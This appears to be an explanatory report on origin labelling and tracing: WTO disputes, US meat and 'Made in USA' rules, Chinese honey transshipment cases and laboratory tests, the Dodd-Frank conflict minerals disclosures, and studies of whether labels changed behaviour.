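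The panels in the tuna dispute held that Article III covers only rules affecting products "as such". A rule about fishing methods therefore fell under Article XI, and was unlawful unless the United States could justify it. Howse and Regan answer that Article III refers to laws "affecting" the sale of products, and a law that keeps some tuna out of the shops plainly affects its sale. They also argue that the panels' reading would let a state use some tax credits to favour local firms without any review. Minnesota, for example, once gave a tax credit to small breweries. On the panels' reading, Article III would not cover the credit because it concerns the brewery rather than the beer, and Article XI does not cover tax credits.

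They then challenge the claim that dolphin-safe and other tuna are "like" products and so deserve the same treatment. In their example, a country allows shops to sell dolphin-unsafe tuna only on Thursdays, whoever caught it. Imported unsafe tuna is worse off than domestic safe tuna, but it is treated exactly like domestic unsafe tuna, and they argue that Article III requires nothing more.

Howse and Regan object to some production rules. They regard a ban on tuna from any country that permits harmful fishing as discrimination by nationality, because it would shut out a boat from that country that had harmed no dolphins. They concede that the production rules politicians propose may be protectionist more often than product rules are, with labour standards more suspect than environmental ones. Defenders of the product/process distinction also worry that a rich country able to refuse goods because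 of how they were farmed or made abroad can impose its own standards on poorer countries that have no vote on them.

WTO rulings have since moved part of the way towards Howse and Regan's view. In 1998 the Appellate Body said that a country could, in principle, make access to its market depend on the exporter's policies, although it faulted how the United States had applied a rule protecting sea turtles. In 2018 it accepted the American "dolphin-safe" tuna label, whose conditions by then varied with the danger to dolphins in each fishery. But in a 2014 case about seal products it read Article III more strictly than Howse and Regan do, and held that a rule is in breach if it harms imports' competitive position, whatever the reason for the rule. On that reading the Thursday law would probably need an excuse if most imported tuna were unsafe. Labels are easier to defend than bans because the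 goods stay on sale. The meat rule lost because it was uneven, and the judges did not object to telling shoppers facts they could not see in the meat.

### Claims that firms choose to make

After the repeal, firms could still put a voluntary "Product of USA" label on beef and pork. Dailyfly's *New USDA Meat, Poultry, and Egg Product Labeling Standards Take Effect* explains that they could do so even if the animals were raised abroad, as long as the meat was processed in the United States. An imported carcass that an American plant cut into steaks could qualify.

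USDA closed this gap in a rule that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Daily Intake's *USDA US Origin Labeling Rule Now in Effect* (2026), a company may make the claim only for meat, poultry or eggs from animals born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. In a beef stew, the carrots must be American too, but the pepper need not be. Companies do not need advance approval, but they must keep documents to support the claim and show them to USDA on request. The rule avoids the main problem in the WTO dispute because a packer that does not want to track its cattle can leave the label off. A shopper therefore learns little from a missing label, since the steak may be foreign or may come from an American ranch whose packer did not want the paperwork.

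For most other goods, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sets the standard. McGuireWoods' *As FTC Increases Enforcement of Made in USA Claims*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that a product advertised as "Made in USA" must be "all or virtually all" made there. This is stricter than the customs test, so a product assembled in Alabama might count as American for customs and still not qualify for the claim.

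The FTC announced three settlements in April 2026, and San Bernardino American News' *FTC Hits Elk River With $4.4M Over Made in USA Claims* (2026) reported another in November. The table also includes the largest earlier penalty, reported in the Justice Department's *Williams-Sonoma Ordered to Pay Record Civil Penalty for Violating an Administrative Order*.

| Company | What the government alleged | Payment |
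|---|---|---|
| Williams-Sonoma | Sold imported household goods as American, despite an earlier order | Over $3 million |
| TouchTunes | Dartboards with foreign chips, cameras and screens | $625,000 |
| Americana Liberty | Flags and display kits, some wholly imported from China | $167,743 |
| Oak Street | Boots with uppers from the Dominican Republic and soles from Brazil | $75,000 |
| Elk River | Safety harnesses with mostly foreign components | $72,527 |

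Elk River's judgment was for $4.4 million, but the FTC suspended all except $72,527 because the company could not pay. Williams-Sonoma received a warning letter in 2018 and an order in 2020 before paying the penalty in 2024. Three FTC commissioners, Slaughter, Bedoya and Khan, called it especially troubling that this was the agency's third action against the company. Americana Liberty and Oak Street also received warning letters before the FTC sued. A firm that makes a false claim can therefore expect the FTC to contact it before it pays anything.

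Shein's settlement in November 2026 was much larger, at $100 million, but it also covered allegations about delivery times and suppressed reviews. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that cotton Shein called American came from China, and that some of its cotton could not be traced to any country (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein disputes parts of this account. Most Chinese cotton comes from Xinjiang, a region whose goods the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes to involve forced labour, so a false claim of American origin can also hide possible forced labour.

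### Honey laundering

Firms gain most from lying about origin when a duty depends on it. In December 2001 the US Commerce Department decided that Chinese honey was selling in the United States for less than fair value, and imposed antidumping duties to offset the difference. The duties reached 221 per cent of the declared value and later became a flat $2.63 per kilogram, according to the Justice Department's *Two Companies And Five Individuals Charged With Roles In Illegal Honey Imports*.

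Imports from other countries then rose quickly, including from some with few bees. Gulf News' *Food detectives on a tough case* cites a beekeepers' association which put Malaysia's capacity at about 45,000 pounds of honey a year, while Malaysian exports to the United States had reached as much as 37 million pounds. Much of the imported honey was Chinese and had only passed through these countries. Neither shipping nor repacking is a substantial transformation, so the honey was still legally Chinese and the importers had to lie about its origin. One network worked for Alfred L. Wolff, a German food trader. Longreads describes how brokers sent drums from China to countries including India, Russia and Mongolia, where workers relabelled them for the United States. They often filtered out the pollen, since it could help to identify where the honey came from.

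Others lied about what was in the drums. Prosecutors alleged that Hung Yi Lin, the US agent for at least twelve importers, had hundreds of containers of honey declared as sugars and syrups. According to the indictment (Justice Department 2015), once the drums reached warehouses in California and Texas, Lin had the syrup labels removed and sometimes replaced with labels for honey from various countries. The honey had a declared value of nearly $11.5 million, and $39.2 million in duties and fees went unpaid.

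Importers could also evade the duty by declaring nearly pure honey as mostly syrup. The duty applied to blends only if they were more than half honey by weight, and chemists could hardly measure how much of a blend was rice syrup. Honey Holding, a large Texas supplier, admitted buying from at least seven shell and front companies that Chinese producers controlled. The customs agency bills the importer named on the entry papers, and a shell company may have no money left when the bill arrives.

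Investigators caught these firms mostly through people and business records. By June 2011 Honey Holding was cooperating with the government, and it let an undercover agent take over as its director of procurement. Jun Yang, a broker, sold to the company without knowing this. When some of his supposedly Vietnamese honey tested positive for a banned antibiotic, he obtained a clean result and told the agent to destroy the first, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Honey Broker Sentenced To Three Years In Prison*. Yang had brokered 778 container loads and avoided $37.9 million in duties and fees. He paid $2.89 million and went to prison.

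The companies were punished more lightly. Groeb Farms, the largest industrial honey supplier in the country, bought 1,578 containers of illegally imported Chinese honey, on which $78.8 million in duties went unpaid. Prosecutors set its fine according to its ability to pay, at $2 million, or about 2.5 per cent of those duties. The company's own audits and inspections had raised serious concerns, but two executives kept buying the honey and gave false information to the board and to customers.

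Informants and shipping records also mattered in later cases. Harman reports in *Chinese Honey Illegally Imported, AGAIN, Labeled As From Vietnam* that one seizure of nearly 60 tons began when a Midwestern honey packer told agents that a supplier's laboratory reports looked altered. According to ICE, the US immigration and customs enforcement agency, agents found another load, probably from the same exporter, by searching shipping records. In both cases, agents already suspected the honey when the customs laboratory found a match of more than 99 per cent with Chinese honey.

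Dishonest importers tell the same lies about goods whose origin no laboratory could identify. MGI, a plastic resin distributor, paid $6.8 million to settle claims that it had knowingly failed to pay duties. The Justice Department tied the case to false origin declarations for Chinese resin.

### What a laboratory can infer from honey

Customs chemists first looked for chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that had turned up in Chinese honey. A former director of the customs laboratory in Savannah told Gulf News that producers stopped using it soon after word of the test got out. Any beekeeper can stop using a drug, which makes it a poor marker of origin, so better tests look for traces that come from the place where the honey was produced.

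Pollen can help show where honey was made, because bees carry it into the hive from nearby plants. An analyst can identify the plants under a microscope and compare the mixture with honey of known origin. But a processor can filter the pollen out or add some from elsewhere, and many plants grow on both sides of a border. Researchers working with the Department of Homeland Security have since sequenced plant DNA in 300 honey samples to build profiles for each country. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS S&T and partners use DNA to protect US consumers* reports that they recovered DNA even from honey without pollen, which would make filtering less useful to a smuggler.

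**Stable isotopes** are forms of an element that differ in weight and do not decay. Corn and sugar cane contain slightly more of the heavier form of carbon than most plants that bees visit. A chemist compares the carbon in the honey's sugars with the carbon in its protein, and a gap of more than one part per thousand indicates added corn or cane syrup. The standard method cannot reliably detect less than about 7 per cent of added syrup, and it misses rice syrup because rice has the same carbon signature as most flowers. Hydrogen and oxygen isotopes are more useful for tracing where honey comes from, since rain that falls far inland or at high altitude contains less of the heavier forms, and nectar reflects the local rain. They can separate honey from different climates, but honey from southern China and northern Vietnam is hard to tell apart this way because the two regions have much the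 same climate.

**Trace elements.** Plants take up metals from the soil in proportions that vary from place to place. Since 2002, the customs laboratory has tested honey by dissolving it in acid, measuring the metals and using a statistical model to find which country's reference samples it most resembles. The laboratory treats a match as conclusive only at 90 per cent or more, partly to allow for gaps in its reference samples.

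Those samples limit what the method can do. A model can assign honey only to countries in its database, so it will match honey from anywhere else to the country in the database whose honey is most similar. In 2009 customs decided that a shipment declared as Vietnamese was Chinese, then withdrew the finding because it had no authentic Vietnamese honey to compare with the shipment. Congress ordered the agency in 2016 to build a fuller honey database and to report on the limits of its tests, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk. Chemists now travel to collect samples, and one went to Taiwan and India in late 2012.

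Error rates are hard to pin down. Gulf News reports that in 2008 the laboratory showed with about 90 per cent accuracy that honey from Thailand, the Philippines and Russia was really Chinese. The share of accusations that are wrong depends on which containers customs tests. Suppose it tests 1,000 containers, 100 of which hold Chinese honey, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both Chinese and other honey. It will correctly flag 90 containers and wrongly flag another 90, so half the accusations will be wrong. If customs instead uses tips and shipping records to find a batch in which half the containers hold Chinese honey, only one accusation in ten will be wrong.

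Tests of a product's origin can conflict with its paperwork. In 2011 Lamex Foods imported three containers of honey declared as Vietnamese, and customs tested three bottles from each. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Application of Further Review for Protest 1601-13-100280* (2017), one bottle from the first container matched Vietnam, but results for the other two and for all three from the second container were inconclusive. All three from the third container matched China at more than 94 per cent, and customs demanded antidumping duty on that container.

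Lamex produced an unusually full chain of custody. It included invoices naming the individual beekeepers, factory spreadsheets linking each delivery to a numbered lot, and a report from an independent auditor that had sampled and sealed every drum. A German laboratory had also found the pollen consistent with Vietnam. Customs called the effort commendable but rejected all of the evidence. The collector had delivered the honey to the factory in February, but the auditor did not seal the drums until late June, so for four months someone could have swapped the honey or mixed in some from China. The German laboratory had not said whether the pollen was also consistent with China. The quantities did not match either, as the invoices added up to 27,491 kilograms and the factory's records to 27,356.

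The law presumes that a customs laboratory result is correct, so Lamex had to show that the test was wrong. Lamex suggested that the bees might have eaten Chinese feed, which could have produced a false match. But the feed manufacturer would not say where the feed came from, and Lamex had no sample to test. In 2017 customs upheld the duty of about $49,000 on 62 drums.

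## Why can most companies not say where their conflict minerals came from?

A company that sells phones has to account for tiny amounts of metal in hundreds of parts, and it rarely knows which mine, or even which country, the metal came from. American law lets it report that it doesn't know. Lamex Foods, by contrast, lost its dispute over 62 drums of honey even though its invoices named the beekeepers.

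The law, section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. People call these metals and their ores conflict minerals because armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) raise money from the mines, for example by charging miners for access. Congress hoped to cut off some of that money by making companies report what they bought. It left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies with publicly traded shares. The SEC (2012) announced the rule in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in May 2014.

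### What the rule requires

A company first works out whether the rule applies to it. It does if the company reports to the SEC, makes a product or hires someone to make it, and needs one of the four metals for the product to work or for its production. Hinckley Allen's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Conflict Minerals*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a smartphone, where a metal needed for only one function still counts as necessary to the phone. The rule sets no minimum quantity, according to Katten's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Regarding Conflict Minerals Disclosure*, another law firm's guide, so a few milligrams of tantalum are enough. The rule does not cover a shop that only puts its logo on someone else's generic phone.

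The company must then make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", a good-faith effort to find out whether its metals came from scrap or from the "covered countries", the SEC's term for the DRC and its nine neighbours. The SEC did not prescribe a method, but it said that a company could rely on reasonably reliable statements about the smelters that processed its metal.

If the inquiry gives the company reason to believe that its metal may have come from a covered country and may not be scrap, the company must carry out due diligence. It must follow a recognised framework to investigate the metal's source and chain of custody, and whether the trade benefited armed groups. Nearly all companies use the framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The company describes what it did and found in a conflict minerals report, which it files with an SEC form called Form SD and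 posts on its website.

The rule also called for a narrow independent audit of the report. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence in line with the framework and whether it did what the report describes. A company could pass without knowing which mine supplied it, as long as it had asked properly and accurately reported that it could not find out.

The SEC's final rule is easier on companies that do not know where their minerals came from than its draft was. Under the draft, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Rules Implementing Dodd-Frank Requirement Conflict Minerals Reporting*, a company would have had to do due diligence if it could not establish that its minerals came from outside the region. The final rule requires due diligence only when a company knows or has reason to believe that they came from the region, so a company that gets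 uninformative replies can argue that it may stop there. The SEC also let companies describe products as "DRC conflict undeterminable", without an audit, for the first two years, or four for smaller companies. After that, a company that could not trace its metal would have had to describe the product as not found to be "DRC conflict free", but an appeals court held in April 2014 that compelling this phrase violated the First Amendment.

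That ruling removed the main consequence companies faced for not knowing where their minerals came from. A phone company that cannot trace its tantalum only has to report that it tried to find out, whereas USDA's food rule requires a bottler who cannot tell whether its soybeans are bioengineered to print the bioengineered label.

### What companies reported

*Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, reviews a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings that companies made in 2023. About 94 per cent of companies had done due diligence. Of these, 62 per cent could not determine whether their metals came from the covered countries, 33 per cent concluded that they may have, and 5 per cent gave no clear answer. None reported that its metals came from outside the region or that they were all scrap.

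The estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the true share of "could not determine" answers could be anywhere from about half to nearly three-quarters. The finding that no sampled company had ruled out the region is more precise. If more than about 3 per cent of all the companies that did due diligence had ruled it out, a sample of this size would have included at least one of them 19 times in 20. About 30 such companies could therefore exist.

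GAO searched every filing for audits, so these counts have no sampling error. Seven of the 1,017 companies submitted an audit, and another 114 explained that SEC guidance excused them from submitting one.

Companies seem to have become less certain as they investigated further. After their initial inquiries, 15 per cent had decided that their metals did not come from the region, and 1 per cent that they were all scrap. Since 94 per cent of companies went on to due diligence, most of these companies must have done so too, and none of those that did still ruled out the region in its final answer. Only 15 per cent of the companies that did due diligence could say whether their metals had financed armed groups, and all of those said they had not.

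The initial inquiries have become more informative since the first year, though not steadily. The table gives GAO's estimates for selected years, leaving out unclear answers and scrap.

| Year of filing | May be from a covered country | Not from a covered country | Could not determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 4% | 24% | 67% |
| 2015 | 29% | 19% | 42% |
| 2018 | 38% | 17% | 27% |
| 2022 | 35% | 12% | 41% |
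| 2023 | 47% | 15% | 33% |

Companies have got better at recognising that their metals might come from the region, but no better at ruling it out. They have not clearly improved at determining origin either. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings found that 53 per cent still could not do so after due diligence, which is too close to the earlier 62 per cent to show a change.

In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (2016), Kim and Davis studied the first conflict minerals reports from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80 per cent could not determine the minerals' country of origin, and only 1 per cent could certify their products as conflict-free beyond reasonable doubt. Companies with larger and more dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict-free, which suggests that the problem was partly the supply chains themselves and not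 only a lack of effort.

### Following a capacitor back to the mine

The supply chain for the tantalum in a phone shows where information about a mineral's origin gets lost. Tantalum is used mainly in capacitors, small components that store electric charge. In the eastern DRC, miners with hand tools dig up coltan, a tantalum ore. A trader buys their sacks, and an exporter combines them with others and ships the ore to a smelter. The smelter extracts the tantalum and sells it to a capacitor maker. The capacitors may pass through a distributor before they reach a company that assembles circuit boards. Another company fits the board into a phone for the brand that sells it.

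In the European system for GM soybeans, sellers pass the information along with the goods. Section 1502 instead requires the company that sells the phone to send questions back up the supply chain, to firms that may have no legal duty to answer.

Nearly all companies (95 per cent in 2023) try to find out where their minerals came from by surveying their suppliers, usually with a standard form from the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body. An industry representative told GAO that a company may work with about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers. Electronic parts sometimes go back and forth between two or three factories before they move on. Some distributors refuse to fill in the form, saying they didn't make anything. Of the companies that ran a survey, 42 per cent reported that some suppliers had not replied, and 43 per cent of all filers reported incomplete or inaccurate answers.

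A few incomplete or incorrect answers from suppliers are enough to prevent a firm conclusion. If a company has 1,000 suppliers, and each has a 99.5 per cent chance of answering completely and correctly, the chance that all of them do is less than one in a hundred. Without all of those answers, the company can't rule out the region as a source. But a single credible answer that mentions Rwanda is enough for it to report that its metals may have come from there.

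Suppliers also tend to report the smelters for everything they buy, whichever product the customer is asking about. Suppose the capacitor maker buys tantalum from three smelters, only one of which takes Congolese ore, and the phone's capacitors contain metal only from the other two. The capacitor maker still lists all three, because it fills in one form for all its customers. The board assembler combines this list with those from its other suppliers and passes it on. The phone company may end up with the names of 200 smelters, a few of which handle ore from the DRC, and no way to tell whether any of that ore ended up in its phones. In 2023, 66 per cent of companies reported trouble with complex supply chains or with getting information about particular products.

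### Smelters as the chokepoint

The smelter is the obvious place to check where minerals came from, because the world has thousands of mines and a vast number of factories that use these metals, but a limited number of smelters and refiners. GAO has called them a "choke point" since 2016. But smelting also destroys evidence of origin. Tantalum, tin and tungsten ores come out of the ground with other rock that can help identify where they were mined. The smelter removes this rock, much as a refinery removes DNA from soybean oil, and blends the metal.

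Several industry programmes therefore audit smelters. In the largest, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, independent assessors examine a smelter's management and sourcing practices. The programme publishes a list of the smelters that meet its standard, which a phone company can compare with the smelters its suppliers named. About 79 per cent of companies used data from such a programme in 2023, and one reported removing every smelter that did not conform.

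But a place on the list shows that a smelter buys responsibly. It doesn't show where the metal came from, which is what the rule requires companies to investigate. Smelters regard their sources as commercially sensitive, so some programmes describe them only as high-risk or low-risk countries. Others publish one combined list of every country from which any of their smelters buys. A phone company can therefore have decent grounds for thinking that its tantalum did not finance a militia and still be unable to name the country it came from. So the 62 per cent figure makes companies look more ignorant than they are about whether their minerals financed armed groups, which is what Congress cared about. The difference can't be very large, though, because so few companies were prepared to say anything about armed groups.

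The audits also depend on smelters agreeing to take part. Some have left, arguing that many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule. One industry representative thought that companies further down the supply chain were putting less pressure on smelters than before. In 2016, GAO recommended that the Commerce Department assess the accuracy of the private audits that companies file under the rule, but the department had not done so by February 2023.

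### Tagged bags

A smelter can't see a mine on another continent either, so it relies on tracing schemes that operate near the mines. At a mine that inspectors have approved as free of conflict, workers put the ore in a bag with a numbered tag, and records track the bag by its number to the point of export. These schemes do produce real information. One organisation that works in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi logged 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and rated 159 of them highly serious, including a report that militiamen had burned down a mining policeman's house and kidnapped his family.

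A tag on a bag of ore does not prove where the ore was mined. In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had allowed ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, to receive tags from approved mines in the provinces of North and South Kivu. UN investigators have also found smugglers using a scheme's documents to bring illicit ore into the official supply. Once ore has the wrong tag, every later record can be accurate and still support a false origin, so a smelter that checks its paperwork carefully will pass the ore on as clean.

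Someone could catch falsely tagged minerals by comparing quantities. If an approved pit can yield two tonnes a month and five tonnes leave under its tags, three came from somewhere else. Beekeepers used the same reasoning about Malaysian honey. But the comparison requires a recent, honest estimate of what each pit produces, which is hard to get because the mines are remote and often dangerous to visit. Approved mines are supposed to have their certificates renewed every year, but a Congolese official told GAO that inspectors reached only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021.

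The schemes also depend on someone keeping order around the mines. In December 2023 the UN investigators reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. Six months later they reported that armed groups, including the rebel movement M23, still controlled the mineral trade there. Some of the ore was going to Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports rose by half in 2023. Ore that crosses the border undetected can reach a smelter labeled as Rwandan. Rwanda is also a covered country, so the phone company's answer may not change, but the ore can no longer be traced to the armed group.

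### Why gold escapes

Gold is the hardest of the four conflict minerals to trace. A kilogram takes up little more space than a golf ball, so it is far easier to hide than coltan of the same value. Anyone with a furnace can also melt gold from several mines into one bar.

Legal export is also expensive. IMPACT, a non-governmental organisation that ran a project to sell traceable Congolese gold, found that taxes and other costs took about 12 per cent of the value of small-scale gold legally exported from Ituri province, and 19 per cent in South Kivu. Smugglers can avoid these costs. Neighbouring Uganda abolished its royalty on gold in 2017. The UN investigators reported in 2019 that smugglers took most gold from small mines out of the DRC, usually to Dubai through a neighbouring country. Traders there can sell it into the official supply, and much of it becomes jewellery for markets in the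 Middle East and Asia that the SEC rule does not cover.

Gold is a problem for most of the companies that file, because 68 per cent reported using it in 2023. A phone company might trace all its tantalum, tin and tungsten and still be unable to say where every mineral in a phone came from, because it can't trace the thin layer of gold on the connectors.

Chemical testing may help a little. In 2021 the Swiss refiner Metalor and the University of Lausanne announced a method that compares a sample of mined gold with profiles of ore from known mines. Like the customs laboratory's honey tests, the method needs reference samples from the right places, and it must be used before a refiner mixes the gold.

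### What the SEC's staff excused

After the appeals court ruling in April 2014, SEC staff told companies that they did not have to use any of the three labels, "DRC conflict free", "not found to be" conflict-free or "undeterminable". Companies needed an audit only if they chose to call a product conflict-free, and none of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample made that claim.

The SEC staff issued the second statement in April 2017, after the final judgment in the case. They said they would not recommend enforcement against a company that reported only on its country-of-origin inquiry, even if the rule also required due diligence and a conflict minerals report. The statement is still in force, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's reminder to clients. The staff's statement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still bring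 a case.

Some people in the industry told GAO that companies had taken the statement to mean there would be no penalties, and that some had stopped filing. The filing counts give this limited support. Filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, and the largest yearly drop, 65 filings, came in 2017, when the staff issued the statement about eight weeks before the deadline. But filings had already fallen by 38 and then 53 in the two previous years, and the decline slowed after 2017. Mergers and companies going private explain part of the decline.

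Most companies that do file still go well beyond what the SEC staff will enforce. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, another law firm's commentary, attributes this to habit and to confusion over how to apply the 2017 statement. A representative quoted by GAO pointed instead to market pressure and fear of losing business. If that is right, much of the system now depends on customer demand, and the audit is the weak part because customers don't ask for it.

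### Europe asks the importers

The European Union put the duty on companies closer to the smelter. Under Regulation 2017/821, which has applied since January 2021, companies that import the ores or metals into the EU must carry out due diligence on the OECD model and have independent auditors check it. Small importers are exempt, but the thresholds are set so that the rules cover at least 95 per cent of the import volume of each mineral or metal. An importer of metal can skip its own audit if it shows that every smelter in its supply chain has passed one. The regulation covers conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world, so companies have less reason to single out the DRC as suspect.

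A German capacitor maker that imports large amounts of tantalum powder has to know its smelters and may well buy from them directly, so it has a much better chance of finding out where the metal came from than a phone brand five firms away. But the regulation applies to metal, not to goods that contain it, so no one has to account for the tantalum in a phone assembled in Asia and imported into Europe. European manufacturers that buy their metal from an importer have no duty either.

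National authorities check importers after the fact and can order them to correct a failure, but the regulation itself provides no fines. It required the European Commission to review how well the system works by January 2023 and every three years after that. In these reviews, the Commission must measure how many manufacturers further down the chain have their own due diligence systems and consider whether authorities should be able to penalise importers that persistently fail to comply.

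### The campaign to end the rule

Republicans in Congress are trying to repeal section 1502. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan congressman, introduced a one-page bill to do so, H.R. 7085, in January 2026. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 a week later and sent it to the full House on 19 March (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was still waiting for a vote in June, according to wtfvote.us (2026), a site that tracks bills. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

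The committee's leaders have also tried a route that does not need a vote. On 2 June 2026, Huizenga and the chairman, French Hill, wrote to President Trump asking him to consider whether the recent peace agreements between the DRC and Rwanda justify ending the rule, or at least to revise or waive it (House Financial Services Committee, 2026).

Some advocates of repeal argue that the conflict minerals rule drives American companies out of central Africa, where Chinese firms take their place. They quote a Rwandan minister as saying that it had produced an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one, and they cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office that it had not reduced violence. They say companies spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, figures that come from 2015 press reports. The National Association of Manufacturers, which also wants repeal,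 had predicted in 2011 that companies would initially have to spend between $9.4 billion and $16 billion. The two estimates may count different things, but the prediction still looks badly wrong.

The letter's best evidence on the filings comes from Jeff Schwartz, a law professor who concluded in 2016 that they did not contain enough information for the law to work as Congress intended. He blamed the statute, the SEC's rule and the companies' own efforts. His conclusion supports rewriting the rule as much as repealing it, because Congress could fix the statute and the SEC could fix its rule.

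Supporters of the rule make a narrower case than its sponsors did in 2010. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR opposes deregulatory bills in January 22, 2026 House Committee on Financial* (2026), a letter from a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups, argues that many investors use the disclosures to judge risks in companies' supply chains. People in the industry told GAO that the rule had pushed companies to learn about their suppliers and given them a reason to drop smelters that failed audits. Investors can learn something from a filing even when the company cannot name a country of origin, because the filing also shows how many smelters the company identified and what it did about those that failed audits.

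The President can waive the rule much more easily than he can end it. According to Ropes & Gray, he can waive it for up to two years and only has to determine that doing so is in the interest of national security. To end it for good, he must certify that no armed groups are still directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the UN reports on M23.

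## Did the rules change what buyers, firms and armed groups did?

Advocates of repealing the conflict minerals rule cite GAO's finding that it has not reduced violence in the Congo. But a company's filing can affect a militia only if someone acts on it. Shoppers might choose a different product, firms might change their ingredients or suppliers before they publish to have something better to report, and campaigners and investors might use the published information to press particular companies.

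To measure any of these effects, researchers must estimate what would have happened without the rule. Most compare the change in a group the rule covered with the change over the same period in a group it did not cover. If sales of a labelled cereal fall by 5 per cent while sales of a similar unlabelled one fall by 3 per cent, they attribute the extra 2 percentage points to the label. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.

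### Shoppers in Vermont

Vermont's GMO labelling rule took effect on 1 July 2016 and lasted 28 days before the federal law cancelled it, although many packets carried the label for months afterwards. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used 7,871 survey responses to compare opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country, on three dates before the labels appeared and two after. They estimated that the labels had reduced opposition to GM food by 19 per cent. They suggest that a plain label gives people a sense of control, but their data could not show why opinions changed.

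The 19 per cent estimate is fragile. Vermonters answered a phone survey about whether they supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply, while people elsewhere answered an online survey about how worried they were that GM food would harm their health in the next two weeks. The method removes a constant gap between the two sets of answers, but worry and opposition may change at different times. The simple comparison showed a fall of 0.28 points on the five-point scale, or about 7 per cent. Kolodinsky and Lusk based the 19 per cent figure on a larger fall of 0.59 points, which they found when they allowed Vermont its own trend over time. That trend had been upward before the labels.

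Average opposition in Vermont was 3.74 in March 2014, rose to 4.01 in March 2016 as the law approached, and was back to 3.72 in March 2017. The average elsewhere was 3.19 at both the start and the end, so over the three years opposition in Vermont barely changed relative to the rest of the country. The labels may only have reversed a rise in opposition that the argument over them had caused.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021) tracked breakfast cereal sales in more than 10,000 grocery stores from 2012 to 2017. They compared Vermont with a "synthetic" Vermont, a weighted mix of Maine counties whose cereal sales had moved like Vermont's before 2013. Maine had also passed a labelling law, but it never took effect.

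Sales of GM and non-GMO cereals showed no detectable change after Vermont's law came into force. The market had shifted earlier, before any compulsory label existed. In the three years after Vermont's lower house passed the bill in May 2013, the market share of cereals with a voluntary non-GMO label rose by 1.55 percentage points more in Vermont than in the synthetic version of the state. Shoppers who wanted to avoid GM ingredients could already look for that label, though at a higher price. Pazuniak (2018), in a thesis on grocery prices in Vermont and Oregon, found that non-GMO goods cost about 5 cents an ounce more.

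The big cereal makers put the GMO label on packets nationwide from April 2016, so shoppers in Maine could see it too, which weakens the comparison with Vermont. Adalja and colleagues think few people outside Vermont noticed it, because it was inconspicuous and the companies did not advertise it. A simple before-and-after comparison within Vermont also showed no change. But both tests covered only a few months, and the estimate for GM cereals is imprecise enough that their market share could have fallen by about two percentage points.

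### Shoppers at the meat counter

Before the meat-labelling rule, many surveys had found that Americans would pay more for American meat. Taylor and Tonsor (2013), in *Revealed Demand for Country-of-Origin Labeling of Meat in the United States*, checked this against what people bought, using fifty months of supermarket scanner data from February 2007 to March 2011, about two years on each side of the rule. Turkey was exempt, so they could test whether shoppers shifted spending between turkey and the labelled beef, pork and chicken, after allowing for prices and seasons.

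They found no sign of it. The result was the same in each of eight regions, for separate cuts of beef, and when they allowed the effect to fade or to build up gradually. They point out that most of the meat on sale was American anyway and that surveys had found that many shoppers didn't know about the labels.

Turkey is an awkward comparison, because it made up about 5 per cent of spending on the four meats in an average month and 20 per cent in its peak month. The test is also limited, because the model uses month-to-month changes and its main version can detect only whether purchases grew faster after the labels arrived. For beef, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points of growth a month, and a one-time rise of several per cent could easily have gone undetected. Tonsor later repeated the analysis with data from before, during and after the rule and again concluded that the labels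 had probably not affected demand, according to his university's news service (K-State Research and Extension, 2019).

### What the meat labels cost

Congress told USDA to estimate the cost of the labels, and USDA commissioned Tonsor and two other agricultural economists to do most of the modelling. K-State Research and Extension's *Report Finds Mandatory COOL Causes Meat Industry, Consumer Losses* (2015) gives their ten-year estimates.

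| Group | Effect of the 2009 rule | Extra effect of the 2013 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Beef industry | Loses $8.07 billion | Loses $494 million |
| Pork industry | Loses $1.31 billion | Loses $403 million |
| Beef consumers | Lose $5.98 billion | Lose $378 million |
| Pork consumers | Lose $1.79 billion | Lose $428 million |
| Poultry industry | Gains $753 million | Gains $67 million |

Poultry producers gain because the labels cost them little and some shoppers switch to chicken when beef and pork become more expensive. Consumers lose because prices rise and quantities fall. Only about a third of beef and 16 per cent of pork carried the label, so demand for that meat would have had to rise by 6.8 and 5.6 per cent respectively for the two industries to break even. The economists assumed no rise because the purchase data showed none, but Taylor and Tonsor's model could have missed a rise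 of that size.

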